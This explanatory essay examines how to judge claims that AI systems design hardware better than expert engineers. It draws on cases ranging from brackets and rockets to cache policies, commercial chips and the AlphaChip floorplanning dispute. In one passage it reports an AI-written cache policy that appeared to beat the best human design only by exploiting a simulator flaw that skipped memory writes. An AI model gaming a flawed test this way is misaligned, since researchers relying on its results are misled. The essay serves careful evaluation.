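# Judging whether AI-generated hardware designs exceed expert human designs

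## What a claim of better-than-expert hardware design says

Hardware design means specifying a physical object before anyone makes it, such as the shape of a bracket, the circuits of a chip, or the joints of a robot. Engineers have used computers for this for decades, first to draw, then to calculate, and more recently to make some of the design decisions. Some AI systems search many possible shapes or layouts for one that scores well. Others are language models that write the code describing a chip's circuits.

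Developers often report that AI-generated hardware designs are better than human ones. NASA describes spacecraft parts that weigh less than human designs, tolerate higher loads and take a fraction of the time to develop. In *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, OpenAI reports improvements of up to 14% over "heavily optimized baselines" in a flagship graphics processor from the chipmaker AMD. These are design-superiority claims, meaning statements that an AI-generated design is better than what human experts produce for the same task.

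Whether such claims hold matters for forecasts of rapid industrial growth. *The industrial explosion*, an essay on how AI could transform physical production, describes robot factories that build "more and better robot factories". Building more of them takes automation, but improving them requires better designs. If AI systems could produce better designs than the best engineers, growth could speed up by more than copying alone would allow.

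### From specification to production

An engineer starts from a specification, which lists what the object must do and what it must survive. *Generative Design and Digital Manufacturing* (McClelland, 2022) gives a short specification for a bracket on a balloon-borne telescope. The bracket had to bolt to the telescope on one side and to a light-steering assembly on the other, and stay out of the light's path. It had to survive the accelerations of a parachute opening, which were ten times gravity in one direction and three times gravity in the other two. Its lowest natural frequency had to be above 100 hertz so that an onboard cooler would not set it shaking. The target mass was 0.2 kg.

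The objective is the quantity that the designer tries to maximise or minimise, in this case stiffness at a mass of 0.2 kg. Constraints are conditions that a design either meets or fails, like the bolt pattern and the light path. The engineers chose which requirement to make the objective, and could instead have fixed the stiffness and minimised the mass.

Designers then develop candidate designs. Two expert engineers at NASA worked through four. The first was too heavy, so they cut pockets into it and then tuned the pockets for stiffness. The fourth had a radically different shape that met the requirements, but neither a milling machine nor a metal printer could readily make it.

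Engineers don't build every candidate, because simulation is cheaper. For mechanical parts they usually use finite-element analysis, in which software divides the part into many small pieces, solves the equations for the forces between neighbouring pieces, and combines the results to show stress, bending and vibration across the part. Engineers then build and test prototypes of the candidates that look good. NASA's *SEH 2.0 Fundamentals of Systems Engineering* (2019) separates verification, which shows that a product meets each written requirement, from validation, which shows that it does its intended job in its intended environment. A part can pass verification and fail validation if someone wrote the wrong requirements. Tufts University's *Engineering Method* puts release to production last, after all of this testing.

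In practice the steps loop. At Hot Chips, a chip-industry conference, OpenAI's engineers described the specification of their first chip, Jalapeño, as something that converged during the work, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). The early rounds of the loop carry most of the weight. In an example that NASA gives, a project has spent only about 15% of its lifetime costs during design, while the design itself commits about 75% of them. (NASA adds that the numbers vary from project to project.)

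Chips go through the same stages under different names. Engineers write the circuit's behaviour as code at register-transfer level (RTL). Software turns the code into logic gates, and other software places the gates and routes the wires between them. Engineers judge the result by its power, performance and area (PPA), meaning how much electricity the circuit draws, how fast it runs and how much silicon it covers. Improving one can worsen the others, so "a 14% PPA gain" doesn't show which one improved or what happened to the other two. The finished design is then released for manufacture, a step called tape-out, and its PPA figures are estimates until chips come back from the factory.

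### The six parts of a complete claim

A reader can't weigh a design-superiority claim until the claimant has stated six things:

1. The task, meaning the full specification, including the requirements that nobody tried to optimise.
2. The AI system and its human help: which program, and what people did before, during and after its run.
3. The baseline, which is the design or method that the claimant sets beside the AI's design. In an expert baseline, skilled human designers worked with their usual tools to the same specification.
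4. The metric, and how much of the whole machine it covers.
5. The kind of test, from a simulation through a prototype on a bench to use in the field.
6. The number of attempts behind the result on show, counting failures.

Some papers already disclose the baseline or the human help behind a result. *Infinity Machine* (2026), a paper about an AI agent for research, reports a circuit for matrix arithmetic that uses 77.7% less energy per operation than the original design, which it says was not hand-optimised. The saving is therefore measured against an ordinary starting point, and how the circuit compares with an expert's best effort is unknown. The human operator built the program that scored the candidates, wrote up earlier measurements between sessions, corrected the score range twice and started the second session from the best design of the first. *From Prompts to Silicon* (2026), on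 a competition in chip design with language models, states that the result "is not that an LLM autonomously designed a correct chip". Mentors and professional engineers had finalised nine of the eleven designs that went forward for fabrication.

Other claims are less complete. ServeTheHome's notes on the Jalapeño talk record a 56% gain on one multiplier circuit over "a human baseline", but include nothing about who designed that baseline, how long they had or what they were aiming for. The figure alone isn't enough to tell whether the gain is real and impressive or what any competent engineer would get from a second pass.

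Evaluators elsewhere in AI have turned similar demands into a standard. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) covers tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology, but its requirements for human baselines are not specific to those fields. Developers who compare a model with people must report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and any differences between the people's test and the model's. Developers without a human baseline must justify the reference point they use instead.

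### A bracket that is 30% lighter

Suppose a firm announces that an AI system has designed a bracket that weighs 700 g, 30% less than the 1,000 g human-designed one. There is no reason to doubt the 700 g, because it is just volume times density, but almost everything else about the claim is uncertain.

The choice of baseline probably affects the AI's margin most. A designer may have drawn the 1,000 g bracket fifteen years ago, when nobody cared what it weighed. If two good designers now spend a week making it lighter and reach 780 g, the AI's margin over that expert baseline is 10%. If they also use topology optimisation, ordinary commercial software that repeatedly runs a stress analysis and removes material carrying little load, they might reach 720 g, which would reduce the margin to under 3%.

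Leaving requirements out of the task can reverse the result. Suppose the real specification has twelve requirements and the firm's engineers gave the AI system nine. One of the missing three is a sideways load from a technician leaning on the machine, and the human designers included a rib for it. With the same rib, the AI's bracket weighs 820 g, which is still 18% lighter than the old bracket but heavier than the 780 g one.

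The claim also depends on the metric. A bracket that is 30% lighter but also 30% less stiff has the same stiffness per gram as before, so the firm has traded stiffness for lower weight. The weight of the whole machine matters too, since removing 300 g from a 60 kg machine makes it 0.5% lighter.

If an engineer marked out a bracket's bolt holes, picked one of the software's forty candidates and thickened a weak corner afterwards, the design is partly the engineer's achievement. That help doesn't make the bracket any worse, but it means the result is very weak evidence of how the software would do at a firm without such an engineer.

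The 700 g bracket may hold its load in a finite-element analysis but break in a physical test because printing left small voids in the metal. Any metal the engineers then add reduces the 30% weight saving. A simulation can also be right about one property and wrong about another. For McClelland's real brackets, the predicted vibration frequencies were within 3% of the measured ones, but the analysis also predicted that the printed brackets would be stronger than the milled one, and in physical tests the milled one was stronger.

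Attempts can be candidates for the same bracket or designs for other brackets. The system may have generated 200 candidates for this bracket, 199 of them useless. Such systems work by searching, so the useless candidates add to the cost but are not an objection in themselves. If the test is unreliable, however, the winner is likely to be a candidate whose score happened to be too high because of test errors (the optimiser's curse). The firm may also have tried the system on other brackets. If it tried twenty and the human design won on nineteen, "30% lighter" is true only of the one bracket where the system won.

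A complete version of the claim might read: "For a bracket with these twelve requirements, the system produced a 700 g design, chosen from 200 candidates, with four hours of an engineer's help. Two expert designers, given a week and their usual software, produced a 780 g design. Both parts were built and passed the same load and vibration tests. The system's design was lighter for fourteen of twenty such brackets." The margin is now 10% instead of the headline 30%, but the claim is much more informative.

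### Better, faster or cheaper

"Better" describes the hardware itself. "Faster" refers to the time from specification to finished design, and "cheaper" refers to what the design work cost in salaries, computation, software and tests. The cost of manufacturing each copy is separate. People tend to make these claims together. For example, one of OpenAI's slides at Hot Chips was titled "AI helped us build Jalapeño faster and made it better".

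Even for a single part, the claimed improvement can vary widely depending on what is measured. For a bracket, McClelland reports more than three times the stiffness for the mass and an order-of-magnitude improvement in "development time/cost". The human designs took two engineers two days, while the AI designs took one engineer about half an hour, plus about an hour of computation. Assuming eight-hour days, the AI designs took 1.5 hours instead of 16, which is roughly 11 times faster. They required half an hour of engineers' time instead of 32 hours, or about 1/64 of the labour, not counting the cost of the software. Neither ratio can be worked out from the other, and neither measures the quality of the bracket.

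A claim about design speed also needs a defined starting point. In *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), OpenAI credits AI with enabling its team to go from initial design to tape-out in nine months. According to ServeTheHome's report of the talk, the architecture concept dates from late 2024 and tape-out from late 2025, about a year later. OpenAI reports no comparable project without AI, so the claimed effect of AI on the schedule is the company's own judgement.

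The AMD result is harder to classify. OpenAI calls it "roughly a year of progress achieved in less than 5 months". Taken literally, this is a claim about speed, implying that AMD's engineers would have reached the same result about seven months later. The phrase "heavily optimized baselines" suggests a stronger claim, that the model found improvements the engineers had missed and might have continued to miss. Giving the engineers the remaining seven months and seeing whether they catch up could distinguish the two claims, but OpenAI has published no such comparison.

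Speed can improve quality, since a team that tries ten variants in the time it used to need for one will often find a better design. OpenAI says something like this happened with Jalapeño, where AI's help with the arithmetic circuits let the team fit more computing performance into the chip on schedule. But a comparison of design ability itself must give both sides equal time, computation, tools and test attempts, or openly account for any differences.

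### How much of the design is the AI's

The narrowest scope is parameter tuning, where people have fixed the structure and the AI system chooses values or positions within it. *GenAI for Systems* (2026) describes the search over core counts, cache hierarchies, memory settings and on-chip connections, where engineers look for designs that can't improve in power, performance or area without getting worse in another. Google's AlphaChip, whose layouts the company has called superhuman, also has this scope. It places circuit blocks and optimises layouts but, as Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* notes, doesn't invent the architecture.

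Redesigning a component leaves more open. The component's job and connections stay fixed, but its inside can change. The telescope bracket was a task of this kind, and so was a multiplier in Jalapeño, which OpenAI's models redesigned to use about 15% less cell area and finish in one clock cycle instead of two. Comparisons are convenient at this scope because engineers can check fairly directly that the new component does the old one's job. However, the gains are smaller relative to the whole design. Hardwareluxx's *KI optimiert KI-Chips* points out that OpenAI's area savings apply to individual logic blocks, not the whole chip. If a block covers a tenth of a chip, making it 15% smaller makes the chip 1.5% smaller.

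The broadest claims are that an AI system invented an architecture or a whole machine. According to Tom's Hardware, the startup Architect Labs says its AI generated and verified the logic of an accelerator chip called Redwood after two human architects defined the specification. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) covers a CPU whose design, judging by the title, involved people even less. Redwood has not reached tape-out, and the figures for the new CPU come from pre-silicon tests.

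A win at one scope is weak evidence of a win at a wider one, partly because expert baselines get scarcer as the scope widens. Many engineers have designed multipliers that do the same job, but probably no expert team has worked to the specification of a new processor. A wide scope also gives the AI system room to change the task. OpenAI asked five of its models to speed up two small open-source processor cores, and separately to design cores from written requirements. At the same computing budget, all five scored higher when they started from the requirements. OpenAI notes that a model starting from requirements could omit features of the original cores, such as performance counters and additional instructions, that may have done little for speed on the test programs. It thinks this could explain part of the advantage, but doesn't estimate how much.

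## Choosing a fair human baseline

Even when experts have designed the same kind of part, a developer has to choose which of their designs to use as the baseline. The options range from an ordinary product to the winner of a contest between expert teams, and an AI-generated design can easily beat the first but lose to the second.

### What beating each baseline shows

A product already on sale is the easiest baseline to get, because anyone can buy one and measure it. Beating it shows that the new design may be worth selling, but is weak evidence of design ability, because the product's designers may have cared more about price, reusing old tooling or compatibility with last year's model. A product is a stronger baseline when its makers compete on the quantity that the AI system improved. For example, processor companies compete on speed and chip area, so a current flagship processor is a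 strong baseline for those.

Other researchers have often tried and failed to beat the best published design, so a design that beats it improves on what is publicly known. But companies may have better designs that they keep secret. Researchers also design for particular test conditions, and the best design under those conditions can perform poorly under others.

A developer who hires an expert can avoid that mismatch by giving the expert exactly the AI system's task. But experts differ. Suppose the weights of skilled designers' brackets for one specification follow a bell curve, with an average of 780 g and a standard deviation of 30 g. An AI system's 750 g bracket is then lighter than the work of about five designers in six. But the lightest of ten such designers' brackets would average about 734 g, and the AI's bracket would beat all ten less than one time in five. A developer who hired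 one of the ten at random would probably report, truthfully, that the AI beat a human expert, but this would leave open whether the best designers are better than the AI.

Having several expert teams work separately gives both a typical human result and a best one. This is the only human baseline directly relevant to superhuman design, meaning design that reliably beats the best expert teams on the full specification, with the same budget, across many tasks. Hiring several teams is expensive, but open engineering contests sometimes provide the comparison for free.

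Comparing an AI system with a strong conventional optimiser shows whether the AI adds anything to the software engineers already have, which a comparison with an expert working by hand can't show. In some parts of chip design, unaided people have long been an outdated baseline. Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas* reports the view of Igor Markov, a chip design researcher, that placement algorithms now routinely outperform human designers. An AI system that places circuit blocks better than an engineer working by hand may therefore be no better than ordinary software. But a system that beats the software alone could still lose to an expert who knows how to use that software. The hardest baseline to beat, and the most informative, is several expert teams with good optimisers.

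### Matched budgets and normal software

A comparison has a matched budget if both sides have equal resources or it openly accounts for the difference. People may underestimate how much the number of attempts matters. If two designers are equally skilled and their attempts vary randomly around the same average, the best of ten attempts will be about 1.5 standard deviations above that average, and the best of 3,000 will be about 3.5 above. The designer with 3,000 attempts will nearly always win. This model is crude because real designers learn from one attempt to the next, but more attempts also give them more chances to learn.

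Strict equality isn't always sensible. No engineer can study 3,000 simulation results one at a time, and a simulation that costs a few cents isn't equivalent to an hour of an engineer's salary. The developer can instead add up the cost of salaries, computation, software licences and tests on each side and compare designs with the same total cost. That total should include the whole training run if the developer trained the model for one bracket, but only a small share of it if a general model works on thousands of tasks.

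Experts need their normal software because engineers use it in their jobs. Part of an engineer's skill is knowing which optimiser to run, what problem to give it and when to distrust the result. An AI system that calls a simulator thousands of times also uses software, so denying software only to the humans makes the comparison unfair. In the bracket example, an optimiser helped the two designers cut the weight from 780 g to 720 g, which removed most of the AI's lead.

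Woldseth, Aage and colleagues (2022), in *On the use of Artificial Neural Networks in Topology Optimisation*, define AI in a way that excludes topology optimisation, because its programmers wrote all of its rules in advance and it learns nothing from one problem that it could use on the next. On that definition, a human with a topology optimiser is still a baseline without AI. Language models are a harder case. Tom's Hardware reports that chip design teams now look for engineers who are fluent with AI coding assistants, so an engineer's usual tools in 2026 may well include one. A developer can deal with this by listing the tools the experts had.

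*STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard, has requirements that also suit comparisons of hardware designs. Developers must describe the conditions under which people took the test, including the resources they could use. They must also give statistics for the human results, and briefly justify their choice of human figure if it is neither an average nor the same measure as the model's. An average needs no justification, however, so a developer could still compare an AI system's best design with the average human one without explaining why.

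### How common weak baselines have been

The best count of weak baselines comes from a neighbouring field. Engineers predict how air or water will flow by solving partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as pressure vary over space and time. Conventional solvers can be very accurate but slow, so many researchers have trained neural networks to approximate the solutions faster. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, searched for every article that did this for fluid-related equations and compared the network's speed with a conventional solver's. They found 82, of which 76 claimed to outperform the conventional method. Of those 76, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline, 14 used a strong one and two were doubtful.

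McGreivy and Hakim asked whether each article had followed two rules. The first is to compare the neural network and the conventional solver at equal accuracy or equal running time. A conventional solver could also run orders of magnitude faster if its user accepted a less accurate answer, so comparing the speed of a less accurate neural network with that of a very precise solver proves little. The second is to compare with an efficient conventional method, since a poor one can be orders of magnitude slower than a good one.

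McGreivy and Hakim also repeated the comparisons from ten articles, most of them highly cited, with stronger baselines. In nine of the ten, the stronger baseline was at least a hundred times faster than the original. In seven, it outperformed the neural network. Articles that had used strong baselines from the start tended to report smaller gains, so McGreivy and Hakim suggest that more impressive results are more likely to depend on weak baselines.

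These numbers don't transfer directly to hardware, because the articles were about solving equations, not designing objects. The reviewers also judged fairness themselves and didn't choose the ten articles at random. But design comparisons can break the same two rules. Comparing the weights of two brackets of unequal stiffness breaks the first, and comparing an AI system with an engineer who has no optimiser breaks the second.

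Woldseth and colleagues made a similar complaint about hardware design itself. They reviewed attempts to speed up or replace topology optimisation with neural networks, found "few real breakthroughs", and complained that unclear presentations of results had oversold the methods. One popular idea was to train a network to draw the finished structure in a single step, usually by teaching it to reproduce a conventional optimiser's answers to many problems. Such a network might well be faster than the optimiser, but it has little chance of producing better structures, and the computation used to generate its training examples should be counted in the comparison. In 2011, the topology-optimisation researcher Ole Sigmund, a co-author of the review, had criticised an earlier fashion for methods such as genetic algorithms, which Woldseth and colleagues regard as impractical for real problems.

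A later test suggests that the choice of network affected speed more than quality. In *Neural topology optimization* (2024), three kinds of network reached similar scores on most versions of two standard problems, a beam and a bridge, but the number of steps they needed often differed several-fold.

Both reviews are now dated because they cover specialised networks, while more recent claims of superior designs often involve language models that write or revise a design and then test it in a simulator. The baselines in these newer claims range from very weak to very strong.

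### One rocketeer with ten attempts

Simonds (2025), in *LLMs for Engineering*, tested whether language models could design model rockets. The models filled in a form with 28 settings, including the motor, the shape of the fins and the size of the parachutes, and the RocketPy software then simulated the flight. One task was to reach an altitude of 3,048 m (10,000 feet), and the other was to land close to a point 5.65 km away. A score out of 100 combined accuracy with cost, structural survival and a gentle landing.

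The human baseline was one person with several years of experience in university rocketry competitions. He used the same form, list of parts and feedback as the models, and had ten attempts at each task. His best scores were 76.57 for altitude and 91.60 for landing. General-purpose models such as Claude 3.7 and o1 never matched his best scores, even though Simonds gave two of them 30 attempts at the altitude task. Simonds then trained a much smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, by reinforcement learning, which made it more likely to propose the kinds of design that scored well. Its best scores were 79.98 for altitude and 95.6 for landing.

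By the end of training, the model's average design scored about 76 on altitude, roughly level with the expert's best, and about 94 on landing, above his best, so its win didn't depend on one lucky design. But it had needed about 3,000 simulations to overtake him, 300 times his ten attempts, and it had practised on the same tasks on which Simonds scored it. The expert found his best altitude design by the fifth attempt, so a few more tries by hand might not have helped him much. A few thousand tries with an optimiser might have, because engineers routinely use optimisers for problems like this one, with 28 settings and a known scoring formula. Simonds argues that older kinds of reinforcement learning would have needed far more simulations, but he doesn't test them or a conventional optimiser.

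The source of the winning margin is also unclear. On the altitude task, a difference of 3.4 points could come from about 210 m of altitude error or about $230 in the price of the rocket. Simonds gives only total scores for the expert and the trained model, so the model may have designed a rocket that flew more accurately or just a cheaper one. All the scores came from simulations, and nobody built either side's rockets for the study.

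Simonds discloses most of this. He writes that the baseline is one expert and not "peak human performance", and that people with more attempts or with collaborators might do better. But his abstract refers to "human experts" in the plural, and later work has repeated that wording. *TurboAgent* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a paper about designing compressor blades, cites the study as showing that models trained this way "can outperform human experts in rocket design tasks", without mentioning the single expert or the simulated scoring.

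*RocketSmith* (2026), about designing and printing rockets with AI agents, cites the study's opposite finding, that frontier models level off below "human expert performance", and treats this as a fundamental limitation of standard language models. The models tested date from early 2025 or before, so the finding is weak evidence about current ones. Both citations depend on the same person's ten attempts. If Simonds had recruited someone who scored 5 points lower, the general-purpose Claude 3.7 would have been "superhuman" at the altitude task as well, and if that person had scored 5 points higher, no model would have been superhuman at either task.

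### A jumping robot beside its makers' first version

In *Generative-AI-Driven Jumping Robot Design Using Diffusion Models*, Kim, Wang and Rus of MIT built and tested both the human design and the AI design, a clear advantage over the rocket study. They began with a robot of their own design, which jumps when a motor pulls a cord that snaps its diamond-shaped frame upright. They marked out the regions that the AI could change, and a diffusion model, which generates shapes by gradually removing noise, proposed new shapes for the frame's links. After several rounds of simulation and selection from 500 candidate shapes per round, they printed the winner.

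Over 25 jumps each, the base robot averaged 0.39 m and the robot with AI-optimised link shapes averaged 0.55 m, an improvement of 41%. The difference is about five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The abstract overstates the result by describing the 41% as an improvement over "the state-of-the-art design". The base robot drew on earlier published jumpers, but Kim and colleagues didn't test any of those jumpers beside their own. They also report no attempt to optimise the base robot's links by conventional means, and they describe its foot as "intuitively designed". The base robot was a starting point for the AI, not an expert team's best effort at jumping. A press summary on *diffusion models*, a news page of MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, accurately describes a machine that "out-jumped a robot designed by humans".

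The second headline result has the same weakness. With an AI-designed foot, the robot landed safely in 22 of 25 jumps, while the base robot managed only one in 25. An engineer who set out to fix the landings would surely have improved on the original foot too. The new foot was also heavier. When Kim and colleagues combined it with the optimised links, the robot jumped 0.42 m, only about 8% higher than the base robot. The 41% gain was therefore achieved without the safer foot.

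A fairer test would have given a second engineer the same links to reshape, the same simulator and an ordinary shape optimiser. That engineer might also have found the slight tilt in the links, which Kim and colleagues suspect holds the robot down until the cord is very tight. They suspect this because, in simulation, the motor put 1.53 times as much work into the optimised robot before it jumped.

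### Cache policies and the effect of earlier human effort

Chip researchers have better baselines for some design problems, because they have run public contests on them for years. One such problem is cache replacement. A cache is a small, fast memory next to the processor, and when it is full, a replacement policy decides which data to discard. The textbook policy discards the least recently used data. Researchers score policies by how many instructions a simulated processor completes per clock cycle.

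In *ArchAgent*, Gupta, Jain and colleagues (2026) used language models to write new policies, test them in the simulator and revise the best ones. On 19 memory-heavy programs from SPEC 2006, a standard collection that cache researchers have studied extensively, the best human policy was Mockingjay, published in 2022, which ran 7.0% faster than the textbook policy. After 18 days, ArchAgent had a policy that ran 8.0% faster than the textbook one and 0.9% faster than Mockingjay. On a different set of programs, recorded in Google's data centres, ArchAgent took only two days to produce a policy that beat the best human one by 5.3 percentage points.

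The difference between 0.9% and 5.3% probably reflects the human baselines more than the AI. Mockingjay led on SPEC after a series of policies that were each typically 1% to 3% better than the last. The best policies already reached about 90% of the optimal hit rate, so there was little left to gain. On the Google programs, with the simulator's data-fetching features switched on, Mockingjay ran 9.5% slower than the textbook policy. The best human design there was an older policy called SHiP, which ran 2.9% faster than the textbook one. Gupta and colleagues say that designing a policy by hand for such programs would have taken people months. The 5.3 points are therefore a gain over policies that people had designed for other work, and an expert team might have found much of it with a few months to spend on the Google programs.

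The larger gain is still useful. A system that can produce a good specialised design in two days can fill gaps where nobody had bothered to make one, and there must be many such neglected design problems. But the 0.9% gain is better evidence about beating experts, since the larger one is evidence about producing designs with little time and effort.

Gupta and colleagues also tuned their SPEC policy separately for each program and report a 2.4% gain over Mockingjay. They don't report tuning Mockingjay this way, so some of the gain may come from the extra tuning.

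The paper's claim that ArchAgent reached its results three to five times faster than people is based on calendar days, and the policies' creators estimated the human times. The comparison leaves out the computer cluster that ran the simulations and the time researchers spent building the system and checking its output. The abstract says the two-day run happened "without human intervention", but co-author Sagar Karandikar told Tom's Hardware that "there is still a lot of human guidance". Both statements can be true if people set up the search and examined the results but did not intervene during the run.

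Even a shared simulator can favour one side. One early ArchAgent policy appeared to beat Mockingjay by 3% to 4%, several times the real margin, because a flaw in the simulator let it skip certain writes to memory, which were then never carried out. The researchers caught the error. Human designers had used the same simulator in good faith, so the shared test didn't give both sides the same opportunity to exploit its mistakes.

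A follow-up, *ArchAgent v2* (Gonzalez, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to a contest between an AI system and several expert teams. It applied the AI system to the task set by the Fourth Data Prefetching Championship, an open competition held in 2026. A prefetcher predicts which data the processor will need next and fetches it early. The system started from the competition's baseline rather than the winning entry, and obeyed the same storage limits. The organisers' final scoring used held-out test cases, which had played no part in producing or tuning the designs. ArchAgent v2's prefetcher scored 3.8% above the competition baseline and 0.3% above BertiGO, the human winner.

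That win came against good opposition, but it was narrow and uneven. With a single processor core and limited memory bandwidth, the AI's design gained 4.6% over the baseline and BertiGO gained 2.6%. With several cores running at once, the AI's design was about 1.5% worse than BertiGO, so it could have lost a contest that gave more weight to multi-core performance. Gonzalez and colleagues blame the multi-core shortfall on slow simulations, which kept them from using multi-core results until the last stage of the search.

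The budgets weren't equal either. The AI system took about two months and tested more than 12,000 candidates in its first search alone, while the human teams' hours and computation are unknown. The AI's developers could also learn from the contest, and they concentrated first on the cache level closest to the processor partly because the human entries had gained most there. Gonzalez and colleagues' comparison is still the best matched of the four cases, because both sides had the same task, limits and final tests.

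### OpenAI's gains on production chips

Companies rarely enter their best designs in public contests, so the strongest baselines may be inside commercial chips. OpenAI has reported gains on two such chips, its own Jalapeño and AMD's flagship graphics processor. It estimates that changes proposed by its models reduced Jalapeño's standard-cell area by about 13% in the vector unit, which handles many calculations in parallel, and about 10% in the matrix unit. Standard cells are the ready-made logic gates that make up most of a chip's circuits.

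Jalapeño is a real product, and its circuits worked when the chips came back from the factory. But nobody manufactured a version without the models' changes, so the size of the saving can't be confirmed by comparing finished chips. Jalapeño was OpenAI's first chip, and its design was still in progress. Engineers often save area as a design matures, so some of the 13% might have come without the models.

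The AMD baseline is probably much stronger, since AMD's engineers have refined their graphics processors over many generations. Besides the gain of up to 14% on the graphics processor, OpenAI reports that AMD verified single-digit percentage PPA gains in important blocks of its next flagship CPU. OpenAI's model used software from Synopsys, a maker of chip design tools, to check that each rewritten circuit still behaved like the original. This rules out the easiest way to cheat, saving area by dropping a feature. AMD has also put some of the changes into a design it sent for manufacture. A company with AMD's experience is unlikely to do that for changes it thinks worthless, so its decision is better evidence than a benchmark score.

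The figures come from OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in them. "Up to 14%" is the best result, and the average could be far lower. The model also began with the engineers' finished code rather than working separately, so its improvements don't show that it could have designed the circuit itself. Three of the four cases built on human work in some form, since the jumping robot started from a human-designed frame and ArchAgent started from published human code.

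If its figures are right, OpenAI's report supports the claim that engineers got further with the model than the same engineers had without it. That could matter a great deal commercially. To judge how far the model exceeds expert designers, one would need to know how much effort AMD had already put into each block. A 5% gain in a circuit that a good team had spent years refining would be more impressive than a 14% gain in one that nobody had looked at since the previous generation.

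## The dispute over Google's chip floorplanning method

In 2021, Google researchers reported that their AI method laid out parts of a chip at least as well as expert engineers. Google now calls the method's layouts "superhuman", while critics inside and outside the company argue that human experts and ordinary software do better. The dispute is unusually well documented because both sides have released code and one group of critics repeated its tests to answer Google's objections.

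### How the agent places macros

Engineers divide a chip into dozens of blocks and lay out each one separately. A block can contain a few hundred macros, which are large components such as memories, and millions of standard cells. Macro placement means positioning the macros without overlap while leaving room for the standard cells and wires. If connected parts are far apart, signals arrive later and the chip uses more power.

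*A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) describes engineers who place macros by hand, wait up to 72 hours for commercial software to evaluate the layout, and repeat this for months. The paper's method, which Google later named AlphaChip, uses reinforcement learning. A neural network, called the agent, starts with an empty grid and places the macros one at a time, largest first. A simpler program then adds the standard cells in clusters, treating the wires as springs that pull connected parts together. The agent receives a score to learn from only after the standard cells are placed.

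The agent needs tens of thousands of scored attempts, so it can't wait hours for each score. Mirhoseini and colleagues therefore used a proxy metric, meaning a quantity that is cheap to compute and stands in for the performance that matters. Their proxy cost has three terms:

proxy cost = wirelength + λ × congestion + γ × density

For each group of connected components, the program estimates wirelength as half the perimeter of the smallest rectangle around them. Congestion measures how full of wires the most crowded tenth of the grid would be, and density measures how tightly the components are packed. The weights λ and γ set how much congestion and density count relative to wirelength. Lower values are better for all three, and none of them measures timing or power directly.

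AlphaChip can also train on other blocks first, which is called pre-training. For their main results, Mirhoseini and colleagues pre-trained it for 48 hours on 20 blocks from Google's AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). They then trained it for up to six hours on each new block.

### The 2021 claim and its baselines

Mirhoseini and colleagues claimed that AlphaChip's layouts were "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". They compared them with layouts from Google's own engineers and from two conventional methods, the academic placement program RePlAce and simulated annealing. Simulated annealing is a decades-old method that makes random changes to a layout and sometimes keeps a change that makes it worse, to avoid getting stuck.

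The human baseline looks strong because it was the production layout of the previous TPU, which a team had refined over several months. On the five blocks that Mirhoseini and colleagues reported, the wirelength of AlphaChip's layouts ranged from 6% shorter than the engineers' to 0.3% longer. AlphaChip's layouts used less power on three blocks and slightly more on two.

Timing results, measured by negative slack (how late signals arrive), were more mixed. AlphaChip's worst negative slack, the lateness of the latest signal, was better than the engineers' on all five blocks. But its total negative slack, the sum of the lateness across a block, was worse on three. On one block it was 170 nanoseconds against the engineers' 98. "Superior or comparable" fairly summarizes the wirelength and power results but is generous for total negative slack.

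Outsiders couldn't repeat the comparison, because Google kept the details of the five blocks confidential.

### Critics inside and outside Google

The first critics, who worked at Google, improved simulated annealing in an internal study called "Stronger Baselines". They added two kinds of move and a better starting layout, and gave it the same computing resources as AlphaChip. Markov (2024), in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, reports that the improved annealing usually produced better layouts in less time. On 17 public test circuits, AlphaChip's estimated wirelength was about 20% worse.

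Google declined to publish the study. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) write in *That Chip Has Sailed* that an independent committee at the company concluded that the study's experiments didn't support its claims. They also say they gave the committee short scripts with which AlphaChip beat the improved annealing. Satrajit Chatterjee, who co-wrote the study, alleged fraud in a lawsuit after Google fired him. Goldie and colleagues deny any fraud and cite a Google investigator's sworn statement that Chatterjee had admitted having no evidence for his suspicion.

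The main outside test came from Andrew Kahng, a professor at the University of California, San Diego (UCSD), and his colleagues. Kahng had reviewed the 2021 paper for the journal *Nature* and written an accompanying commentary. Communications of the ACM (2023) quotes his remark that the results "can indeed seem magical". He and his colleagues then reconstructed the parts of AlphaChip that Google hadn't released as source code. The first version of *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) found that human experts and simulated annealing beat AlphaChip in most of their tests. Kahng later retracted his commentary.

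Markov combined the two studies and concluded that AlphaChip had not improved on existing methods. He also argued that its timing gains might be luck, since the proxy cost has no timing term. The UCSD group's later tests support this argument. AlphaChip produced total negative slacks from 60 to 355 ns in nine runs on one circuit without pre-training, so a single run on each of five blocks is weak evidence about timing.

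All the main participants have a stake in the dispute. Goldie and colleagues are defending their own method. They point out that Markov co-authored "Stronger Baselines" without disclosing it in his article, and that he held a senior job at Synopsys, which sells competing software. Kahng helped create RePlAce, one of the programs that Goldie and colleagues claimed AlphaChip beat.

*Nature* attached a warning to the 2021 paper in September 2023 and began a second review. A year later it removed the warning and published an addendum by the paper's authors. Goldie and colleagues quote a *Nature* editor as writing that "there is little that actually needs correcting", while Markov says the addendum addressed none of his major concerns.

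### Google's reply in 2024

Goldie and colleagues mainly complain that the UCSD group hadn't run AlphaChip properly. The group had skipped pre-training, which they compare to judging the Go-playing program AlphaGo before it had seen a game of Go. It had also used 26 parallel processes to collect training experience instead of 512, and eight graphics processors instead of 16. It had stopped training before convergence, the point at which further training brings little improvement, on all four circuits with published training curves. Its test circuits also used 45 nm and 12 nm manufacturing technologies, whereas Google's blocks used 7 nm or newer ones, which have different wiring problems.

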